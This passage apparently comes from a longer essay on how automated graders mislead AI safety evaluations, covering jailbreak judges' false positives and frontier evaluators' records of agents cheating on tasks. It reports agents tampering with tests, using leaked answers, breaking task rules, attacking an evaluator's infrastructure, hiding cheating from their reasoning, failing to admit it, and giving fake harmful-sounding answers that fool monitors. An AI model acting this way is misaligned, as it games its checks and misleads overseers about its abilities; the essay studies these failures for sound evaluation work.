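Tests of how well a model resists misuse routinely give the search free access to the grader. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes or weapons, and a jailbreak is any technique that gets an answer anyway. To measure a jailbreak, researchers generate many responses to each request on a list of harmful ones and have an automated judge mark them. Under the usual rule, set out by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack succeeds on a request if the judge marks at least one of up to K responses as harmful.

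Automated attack searches are the clearest real case of evaluator search because they report success if the grader flags at least one response, so a single false positive is enough to produce a false success. A search that stops at its first hit never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. People can read the responses fairly quickly, so researchers have been able to relabel thousands of them.

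Without human labels, a high success rate is hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, neither a check for refusal phrases nor an LLM judge counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the phrase check counted all 50 requests as successes and the LLM judge counted 25. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a warning that a model that refuses a request once may still give unsafe responses if asked repeatedly. They may be right, but grading errors could also explain the judge's count. If the judge scored all 100 responses and wrongly accepted 0.7% of the harmless ones, independently, it would report a success rate of about 50% even if every response were harmless. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and the experiment had no human labels to establish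 how many of the 25 successes were real.

### How each attack uses its judge

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels on a large scale for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, and ran five attack methods against four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The methods differ in how much their search depends on a judge.

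| Method | What the judge does during the search |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Nothing; it marks the responses afterwards |
| GCG | Nothing; the search optimises for something else |
| PAIR | Gives feedback that another model uses to rewrite the request |
| Best-of-N | Picks the most harmful-looking of up to 10,000 responses |
| GCG-REINFORCE | Supplies the score that the search tries to raise |

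Schwinn and colleagues describe PAIR as using a judge's feedback, but they also list it, along with direct prompting and GCG, as independent of the judge. In Nguyen and colleagues' version of PAIR, a judge scores every round. PAIR is therefore a poor control for the judge-driven methods. Direct prompting is also an imperfect control, because Schwinn and colleagues sampled it repeatedly, and repeated sampling accumulates false positives even if the judge only scores the results at the end.

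### What people found among the flagged responses

Labellers saw only responses that a single judge had scored above 0.5 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge was a small model from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 of these responses themselves and paid outside labellers, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, to label another 4,272. Each response was rated from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they found 95% agreement on which responses were harmful.

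Of the 6,642 flagged responses, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were not, so the judge's precision was 22%. The paper swaps the two percentages, but it also reports that each label from 1 to 5 was rarer than the one before, which fits the counts.

The most common label was 1, which is odd because a StrongREJECT judge is supposed to score refusals zero. The judge may have missed many refusals, but I think it's more likely that labellers also used 1 for garbled or irrelevant responses, which had no label of their own.

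Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. Many of the judges' accuracies were close to 50%. With direct prompting, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the cutoff didn't fix this. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC (the chance of ranking a harmful response above a harmless one) ranged from 0.48 with GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 with GCG.

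The researchers also compared responses from early and late in each attack. Human harmfulness ratings stayed roughly flat as the optimisation went on, so a flagged response from late in the search deserves no more trust than an early one. The optimisation may still have been useful, because people read only the flagged responses. If an attack doubled the number of flagged responses and the harmful share stayed the same, it would find twice as many real successes, but the ratings would still look flat.

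In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest judge-scored attack success rate of all the methods, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision.

### Whether the judges were really no better than a coin flip

Most harmless responses in an attack search are plain refusals, which judges usually recognise. Schwinn and colleagues left these out because labelling thousands of them would have used up the budget. One judge had already mistaken all the remaining harmless responses for harmful ones, and keeping only these lowers the measured accuracy of the other judges.

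The effect can be very large. Suppose 90% of harmless responses are refusals that a judge always ranks below the harmful responses, and its AUROC on the remaining harmless responses is 0.56. Its overall AUROC would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.56, or about 0.96, so the judge could pass an ordinary validation and fail one that excludes these refusals. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured precision between 0.81 and 0.94 for a safety classifier and three LLM judges on a more general sample of 596 human-labelled completions.

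"Coin flip" is also probably misleading, because it suggests random error. A judge that agreed with the StrongREJECT judge about every response in the sample would mark them all as harmful, and would score exactly 50% if half were harmful. An accuracy near 50% can therefore mean that a judge makes the same mistakes as the judge that chose the sample.

So the headline is too broad as a description of how judges handle all of an attack's outputs. It is much more accurate for the responses that determine the attack success rate, because the search discards refusals and reports the responses the judge flagged. A second judge of this kind is unlikely to catch many mistakes when it re-grades those reported successes.

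However, the study measured precision under search for only one judge. A search driven by the HarmBench classifier would end on that classifier's own false positives, which this sample wasn't built to capture. The 22% figure also depends on how many responses the researchers labelled from each attack and model, so it isn't the precision of a typical attack. All five judges date from 2024, and none is a leading chat model given a careful rubric, which might do much better.

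### Why multiplying by precision can correct too far

Multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision is the right adjustment when the attacker can't check a response, like the novice with a laboratory plan. If the attacker can check responses, this adjustment can badly understate how often at least one flagged response is real.

If precision is 22% and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one real success is 22% with one flagged response, 70% with five and 91% with ten. But if flagged responses to the same request are always all real or all false, the chance stays at 22%. Most attacks probably fall between these extremes. Schwinn and colleagues plot this probability from their labels, and the plot shows that a single flagged response from best-of-N gives very little confidence that the attack worked. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each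 request instead of stopping at the first.

The corrected attack success rate can also be wrong if precision is averaged over responses while the success rate counts requests. Suppose a search finds 90 flagged responses to one request, all false positives, and 10 to another, all real successes. The attack success rate according to the judge is 100%. The judge's precision over the 100 responses is 10%, so the corrected rate is 10%, but the attack succeeded on one of the two requests, a true rate of 50%.

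Best-of-N is especially exposed to both problems because it draws so many samples. Its fall from first place to last is good evidence that its original rate was inflated, but much weaker evidence that it is the least effective attack. (Later work on correction formulas tries to do better than a single multiplication.)

### Why agreement between judges did not help

Schwinn and colleagues tested whether an evaluator could do without human labels by trusting the responses on which judges agree. Their measure, judge concordance, starts from the fraction p of judges that mark a response as harmful:

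concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The score for each response is one minus the entropy of the vote, where entropy measures how evenly the votes are split. With four judges, a unanimous vote scores 1, a three-to-one vote scores 0.19 and a tie scores 0. The researchers averaged the scores over all the responses to each request and compared this average with the judges' accuracy.

High agreement among the judges did not reliably mean high accuracy. On several requests they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Their average score wasn't clearly related to the human ratings either.

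Some of this is expected, given how the sample was built. A response that fools the StrongREJECT judge probably has features, such as alarming vocabulary or a step-by-step format, that would fool other judges too. Iyengar found the same pattern in mathematics, where many wrong answers fooled most of a panel. But a search selects its successes in the same way, so the unanimous mistakes are a problem for real evaluations too.

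Schwinn and colleagues turned their labels into two datasets. One of them, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. To check that these were hard cases in general, the researchers set aside one judge at a time and tested it on the responses that the other three all got wrong. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, its accuracy would have stayed the same, but for one judge it fell from 54% to 17%. The dataset is therefore a useful source of known failures for testing a new judge, although a low score on it doesn't show how often that judge errs in general.

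ReliableBench does the opposite and keeps the 41 requests whose responses the judges marked most accurately. The judges' average accuracy is 70% on these requests, compared with 57% or 53% on all 100 (the paper gives both figures). The gain is partly a winner's curse, because the researchers used the same labels to rank the requests and to measure accuracy on the top-ranked ones, so new labels would probably give a figure below 70%. Even at 70%, judges get three responses in ten wrong, and an evaluation that drops the hard-to-judge requests can't show how a model handles them. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to judge than explicit violence but no less harmful.

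### Empty jailbreaks

By 2024, Souly and colleagues had tried to reproduce an earlier study's report that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. They found that the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. One example appeared to begin bomb-making instructions, but it contained nothing usable when they read all of it.

To find out how common this was, they collected responses to 60 harmful requests under 17 jailbreaks from four models, one of which had been trained not to refuse. Five paid labellers rated how far each response was jailbroken, and the researchers used the median rating as the gold standard for the resulting 1,361 labelled responses. They then compared several automated judges with the labellers on a scale from 0 to 1.

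| Judge | Average score minus human score | Agreement on the ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, small model | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, GPT-4o mini | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The last column is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order as the labellers' ranking and −1 means the reverse. Checking for refusal phrases exaggerated success and also tended to rank the less effective jailbreaks first, so a researcher who used it to choose among them would have tended to pick a less effective one.

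Souly and colleagues trace the inflation to judges that treat any response that isn't a refusal as a success. Their own judge scores a response as

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

with every term between 0 and 1, so a willing but useless response gets close to zero.

Jailbroken models are willing to answer far more often than their answers are useful, because jailbreaks tend to make the answers worse. The researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so any drop in quality must come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at making ordinary models comply tended to worsen Dolphin's answers and to lower GPT-4o's score on a general-knowledge test with harmless questions. An evaluator who selects for compliance alone will therefore often select for poor answers. PAIR was one of the exceptions,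 getting high-quality answers from well-defended models.

The length of the search explains much of the difference between the small StrongREJECT judge's accuracy in 2024 and its 22% precision in Schwinn and colleagues' sample. In 2024 the judge gave completely harmless responses an average score of 0.035, which is good for a single response. But if even one harmless response in a thousand scores above 0.5, 10,000 attempts at a request that the model never fulfils will produce about ten flagged responses, all of them false positives.

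Souly and colleagues came close to this mistake. No single jailbreak averaged more than 0.74 on any of the three models in their main comparison. When they took the best-scoring jailbreak for each request, the averages rose to between 0.95 and 0.99, and they concluded that leading models of the time remained highly vulnerable. That conclusion may well be right, since some jailbreaks scored well on their own. But the higher averages use the best of 37 attempts as scored by the judge, and the human labels were for other responses. The judge's average score for harmless responses was 0.039. If 3.9% of harmless responses got full marks and the rest got zero, a set of 37 independent harmless responses would include at least one with full marks 77% of the time.

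Translation attacks were still producing false successes in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks, including translation into low-resource languages such as Scots Gaelic and Zulu, on 50 requests and three models. The translation attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a refusal-phrase check, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to an LLM judge with StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first of the eight attacks on the first two measures and last on the third. The researchers read the 50 responses selected for one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal and repeat all the harmful words in the request.

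The LLM judge was sometimes more lenient than the classifier. For a jailbreak based on fictional scenarios, the judge gave a success rate of 37% and the classifier gave 0%. Without labels for those responses, we can't tell which was wrong. Search effort also changed how the attacks ranked. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request led the fictional-scenario attack by 32 percentage points under the original settings. It trailed by 50 points when the researchers limited both attacks to at most five responses, which also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one.

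### Answers that sound harmful but would not work

Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to rate compliance, not accuracy, so malicious code that wouldn't run, or instructions that would fail in practice, could still count as harmful. This is reasonable for a study of whether safety training holds, but the 1,437 "harmful" responses probably include some that are useless. If only useful responses counted as harmful, the judge's precision would likely be below 22%.

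Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, report that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, in which the model made up the content. They propose a set of specialised evaluators that check, among other things, whether the output is factually correct and whether it works. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested models' dangerous knowledge directly, with detailed questions and no jailbreak, and found that a model's jailbreak success rate was a poor guide to that knowledge. They also found that LLM judges tend to base their verdicts on toxic language, and they suspect that many reported successes occur when one model makes up harmful-sounding text and another grades it as genuine.

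Some of the useless answers may be deliberate. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. These answers fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor the researchers tested. More capable models produced more convincing fake answers, and the tendency to produce them varied unpredictably even between models in the same family. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text, did detect the fake answers. However, outside evaluators often lack the access to a model's internals that probes require.

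Decoys can make a model look either more or less vulnerable than it is. They inflate the attack success rate because the judge counts each one as a hit. But if a search stops at a decoy, it doesn't test whether further attempts would have produced a real answer, so its record may contain no genuine example even when the model has a genuine weakness. For dangerous capabilities, missing a genuine weakness is the more worrying error.

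Human labelling doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone without the relevant training can tell whether a model has complied, but often not whether a synthesis route would work. StrongREJECT avoids this problem by using only requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the responses checkable but leaves out the expert knowledge that evaluators of dangerous capabilities worry about most.

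### Judges in searches for misaligned behaviour

Automated searches also look for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage. In Petri, an open tool from Anthropic, one model plays the user and the environment in a conversation with the model under test. LLM judges then score each transcript, and people review those scored as most concerning. False positives collect among these top-scoring transcripts, so the review helps catch errors in individual cases but provides little information about the transcripts nobody reads.

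Measured false positive rates for these judges are scarce, and none seems to be widely cited for Petri or for *Gram* (2026), a similar framework from Google DeepMind. *Gram* reports that Gemini models misbehave in about 2–3% of simulated runs, and attributes many of these cases to overeagerness. If a judge wrongly flagged even 1% of innocent runs, those errors would account for between a third and a half of the reported cases.

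UK AISI's test for spontaneous sabotage of research gave rates above zero for some models, but staff reviewed the flagged cases by hand and attributed them all to errors by the LLM judge. The judge's precision was therefore zero, as it must be whenever the behaviour never occurs. Manual review solved the problem because it covered every flagged case.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that generates many scenarios around one behaviour and reports how often the behaviour appears. The researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best had 0.75. Agreement was strongest for very low and very high scores, which is encouraging because Bloom counts a behaviour as present when a transcript scores at least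 7 out of 10. But a rank correlation doesn't give the false positive rate, and 40 transcripts spread over 12 behaviours leave only three or four for each. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes made by the two models that came out best. A Bloom conversation can end as soon as the behaviour appears, which is the same stopping rule that the jailbreak searches use.

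Gupta and colleagues also tested the whole tool, Bloom, by instructing models to show ten unusual behaviours, one at a time, and comparing each with the same model without the instruction. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read those transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. An automatic comparison would have recorded this as a failure of the judge.

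A test on whole models had a similarly good result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave auditors three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and two benign ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Two benign models are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate, and the test evaluated the person and the agent together, not an automated judge.

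Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, come closest to reporting the needed figures. They cut real coding sessions off partway and had an auditor model continue them towards a situation where an agent might overstep. They told the auditor not to push or retry, so the search was much gentler than a jailbreak. A person who couldn't see the judges' verdicts then labelled ten audits for each of three behaviours.

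| Behaviour | Audits the person could decide | Judge agreed with the person | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a colleague's credentials | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Getting around a file's write protection | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Acting when the user only asked a question | 10 | 7 | 0.55 |

Lim and Neo weighted the precision figures to reflect the full set of audits. Recall was 1.00 for all three behaviours. The judge can have flagged at most seven of the ten audits in any row, and even if all seven flags were correct, true precision could still be about 65%. The researchers say that the check can detect only a badly miscalibrated judge.

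Lim and Neo attribute the 0.55 to the human labeller rather than the judge. In all three disagreements, the agent had answered a question and also edited a file, but had changed only comments or documentation. The rubric counts any edit, so the judge applied it correctly, and Lim and Neo kept the strict rubric for their reported rates. This shows that the judge followed its instructions, but not that the rubric measures overeagerness. A reader who thinks a changed comment is harmless should treat the reported rate for that behaviour as inflated.

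## Scoring disputes in the records of frontier model evaluations

An agent that can run commands can cheat in ways a chat model can't, such as tampering with the tests or looking up the answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has reviewed its own logs for such runs, as have the US and UK government institutes, CAISI and AISI. For one model, METR's estimate changed more than twentyfold depending on how it scored the cheating.

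As the leaderboard cases showed, a search can favour a scaffold because it helps the model cheat, and a review of the transcripts may come too late to help. Suppose an evaluator compares two scaffolds, and every run that succeeds by cheating would otherwise have failed. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 40% | 36% |
| Successes by cheating | 2% | 10% |
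| Measured success with no review | 42% | 46% |
| Measured success if reviewers catch half the cheating | 41% | 41% |
| Measured success if reviewers catch 80% of it | 40.4% | 38% |

Without review, the evaluator keeps scaffold B, although A brings out more real ability. Reading B's transcripts afterwards could lower the reported figure to 36% but wouldn't show that A was better. The evaluator would choose A only if someone reviewed both sets of transcripts first and caught more than half of the cheating.

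METR's procedure avoids some of this. METR chooses a scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then launches six independent runs on each task in a separate, larger set. The fresh tasks protect against a scaffold that merely happened to suit the development tasks, but less against one that encourages cheating, since that tendency may well carry over. METR says it checks for cheating after the large set of runs, which is too late to affect the choice of scaffold.

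### The 50% time horizon

METR reports its results as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

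chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is one half.

The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, though people often misread it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it had a 50% chance of success, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chances varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So extra attempts would have changed the outcome on only a minority of those tasks, unless the model found a way to cheat on one of the attempts.

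### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. METR counted a run as cheating if the model raised its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on ReAct, its basic scaffold. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

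METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Chance of success on a 16-hour task if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 41% |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 82% |
| Scored as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Over 94% |

The last column comes from the formula above with β set to 1, not from METR. This setting reduces the chance of success to h/(h + t) and helps explain why the estimates are so far apart. Once a model passes nearly all the long tasks, small changes in its results produce large changes in the horizon. On this simplified curve, going from 94% to 97% success on 16-hour tasks would double the horizon from about 250 hours to over 500. METR warns that its estimates are unreliable above 16 hours. Only five of the suite's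 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The upper end of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Each scoring rule rests on a different assumption about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Suppose that in six runs of one long task, a model succeeds twice without cheating, fails once and cheats three times.

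Scoring the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 33%. This is accurate only if the model could not have done the task honestly in any of those runs, and a model may well take a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Scoring the runs this way guards against exaggerated claims of progress, but it may lead an evaluator to underestimate a dangerous capability.

Scoring them as successes gives 83%, which is right only if the model would have solved the task honestly in all three. That seems unlikely, particularly on the hardest tasks. (The exploits do demonstrate some skill at finding flaws in software, which matters for some threats, but this isn't the skill that the task was designed to measure.)

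Dropping the cheating runs gives a compromise estimate of 67%. This assumes that the model would have succeeded as often in those runs as in the others. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones and the estimate is too high. Dropping runs also discards data where it is scarcest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

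If reviewers found every case of cheating, the honest success rate on the invented task would be between 33% and 83%. All three rules count undetected cheating as honest success, so even the lowest estimate could be too high.

METR considered none of its three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgement is reasonable, but much of it rests on the expectation that the new model would resemble its predecessors, which an evaluation is supposed to test. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post before publication. METR says they had informally agreed that the review was for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it.

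METR also believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, though it reports no experiment measuring the effect. If it is right, cheating rates depend partly on the evaluator's choices, and an evaluator who tries many prompts may change the rate without noticing. It also suggests closing the loophole, stating the rule clearly and rerunning the disputed tasks instead of arguing over how to score the runs.

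### How the dispute has grown

METR was already finding this behaviour in January 2025. CAISI's *Background* quotes METR's observation that models were trying, often successfully, to raise their scores by altering the tests or scoring code, or by obtaining an existing answer.

By early 2026, agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over eight hours, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). If cheating counts as failure, METR's automatic scoring had a precision of at most 84% on those tasks. The finding is part of a wider study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies, so the pooled rate is a poor guide to any one developer's models.

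GPT-5.4, which METR added to its published results in April 2026, led to a smaller version of the later dispute. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that the model's time horizon was about 5.7 hours if cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours if it counted as success. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of roughly 12 hours, so the scoring rule decided which of the two models looked more capable. These figures deserve less confidence than those for GPT-5.6 Sol because the article is labeled "AI-generated", takes its numbers from an unnamed observer, and misdescribes the time horizon as how long a model can operate by itself.

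If the figures are right, the choice of scoring rule changed the estimated time horizon by a factor of 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of that growth comes from the shape of the curve. On the simplified curve, counting cheating as success raises GPT-5.4's chance of success on a 16-hour task from 26% to 45%, a difference of 19 points, compared with 53 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The disputed share of the results therefore grew roughly threefold, while the gap between the horizons grew tenfold, because GPT-5.6 Sol came much closer to passing every task.

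METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Longer tasks reduce the problem at the top of the curve, but they also give an agent more time to find a loophole. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs judged none of them useful. An agent can't tamper with human graders by editing a file, but their time is limited, and a search over thousands of candidates would use it up quickly.

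### What CAISI found in its old logs

Hamin and Edelman published average cheating rates for CAISI, but the rates varied between models. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which ask an agent to fix real bugs. All five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, so its rate was 1%, against an average of 0.2%. In one case, o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, and it disabled the check instead. Both successful uses of leaked answers came from o3, which looked up later versions of the code. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install software the tasks required.

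On the internal version of CVE-Bench, where the average was 4.8%, several models cheated by finding unintended solutions to the same few of the 15 tasks. This clustering affects how quickly a search accumulates false successes. Suppose a model can't solve any of the tasks honestly, and an evaluator gives it ten attempts at each and counts a task as solved if any attempt passes.

| How a 4.8% average rate is distributed | False successes with one attempt | False successes with ten attempts |
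|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 15 tasks | 4.8% of tasks | 39% of tasks |
| Entirely on three tasks | 4.8% of tasks | 19% of tasks |

CAISI's data probably lie between these cases, but either way, a rate that looks tolerable for single attempts leads to serious error after ten. Clustering also makes the problem easier to fix, because an evaluator can eliminate it by repairing three tasks. CVE-Bench's developers have released an updated version that closes several loopholes.

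Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, all 14 models in CAISI's analysis tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a solution, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, agents edited the test files, but the scoring system restores those files before it grades. These attempts did not affect the reported scores, but that outcome depends on details of the setup. If a new scaffold failed to restore the test files, the same behaviour would start to earn passes, and the new scaffold would appear better to an evaluator comparing scaffolds.

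Loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair. CAISI points out that they effectively penalise a model that follows the intent of its instructions, since it has to solve tasks that another model can skip.

### Attempted cheating in the UK's cyber evaluations

AISI measured how often models try to cheat without being prompted to, whether or not they succeed. In its cyber evaluations, an agent has to find a hidden string by attacking a simulated system, and written rules set out what it may and may not attack. A run counted as cheating if the agent went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited.

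The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports charts showing that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. With 475 runs, chance could move a rate by about three points in either direction, and by more if runs on the same task resemble each other. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance.

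AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating rate, and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested on its basic scaffold, but did not have the highest rate in AISI's tests. The two evaluators used different tasks, instructions and definitions, so their results may not conflict, but they suggest that a model's cheating rate applies only to the setup in which it was measured.

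Figures from different evaluators are also easy to misread because they count different things.

| Record | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | Successful cheating, out of all runs | 0.3% |
| CAISI, internal CVE-Bench | Successful cheating, out of all runs | 4.8% |
| AISI, cyber evaluations | Attempted cheating, out of all runs | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| METR, tasks over eight hours | Cheating, out of apparently successful runs | At least 16% |

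METR's 16% is a share of apparent successes, so the rising numbers do not mean that its models cheated fifty times as often as CAISI's. If agents appeared to succeed on a fifth of METR's long tasks, 16% of those successes would be 3.2% of all runs, which is less than CAISI found on CVE-Bench. For ordinary use, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400 when OpenAI had it redo real coding tasks from its own employees.

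A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible, so any success on it would have been false. The agent tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing code and running it on an external internet service, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked against a less secure system. Giving a model more attempts or a larger budget is normally good elicitation, but on an impossible task the extra effort can raise the score only through attacks like this one.

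### Reviewing transcripts at scale

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to search for cheating in past evaluations, which have too many transcripts for people to read them all. Three reviewer models each receive the full transcript, the original score, material on the intended solution (such as the official fix for a bug), and a rubric that lists known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each reviewer names any type of cheating it finds, cites the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The tool averages the three ratings, and CAISI reported detections with an average of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating in the published figures.

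CAISI presents its cheating rates as lower bounds because human checking can't recover cheating that the tool never flagged. AISI tested its own automated monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it misses. That estimate applies to the kind of cheating that people notice, so a monitor could catch nine in ten of those examples and still miss most of the cheating that is hard for a person to see.

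Even a good monitor may not be enough in an evaluator search, because it becomes part of the grader. If an evaluator discards every flagged run and keeps the best of the rest, the search selects for cheating that the monitor misses. Suppose an agent can't do a task honestly but cheats successfully in 5% of attempts, and the monitor catches 90% of those. Only one attempt in 200 then produces a false success that the monitor misses. If the attempts are independent, a search of 100 attempts has a 39% chance of producing at least one.

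Asking a model whether it cheated does not reliably reveal the missing cases. The models AISI tested did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, helped in only some cases. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and The Decoder reports that it wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases.

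Reviewers also have no gold standard for checking their judgments. A transcript can show that an agent copied an answer, but not whether it could have worked the answer out, which an evaluator measuring capability needs to know. Evaluators also define cheating differently. CAISI counts any success that defeats the purpose of the test, even if no rule forbade it, while AISI counts only cases where the agent goes out of scope or breaks an explicit rule. An agent that crashes a server instead of using the intended vulnerability has cheated by CAISI's definition, but under AISI's the answer could depend on how the task was worded. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* summarises a joint paper that the two institutes and other evaluators have since written on building and validating review tools. Shared methods should make cheating rates easier to compare.

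None of these evaluations deliberately varied the amount of searching. CAISI reused logs from earlier evaluations, in which the models and number of attempts differed between benchmarks, and AISI and METR compared models. The calculations above show how fast false successes could build up if cheating rates stayed the same. To measure the real effect, evaluators would need to hold the model and tasks fixed, try more and more scaffolds and prompts, and have people review the winning runs at each stage.

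A fall in the detected rate would also be hard to interpret. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported the behaviour. METR said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

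## Evidence that graders also hide real success

When METR scores a cheating run as a failure, it may hide the model's ability to do the task honestly. Graders also hide real success in three ways that don't involve cheating.

Graders can hide real success in three ways. The first is false rejection. In the laboratory example, the judge rejected 40 of the 200 plans that would have worked, which directly lowers measured success. The second is failing to pick the best plan, as when a judge gives four plans the same mark and the evaluator submits one of the weaker ones. The third is early pruning. If an evaluator drops every prompt whose first few plans score badly, nobody sees the good plans that some of those prompts would have produced later.

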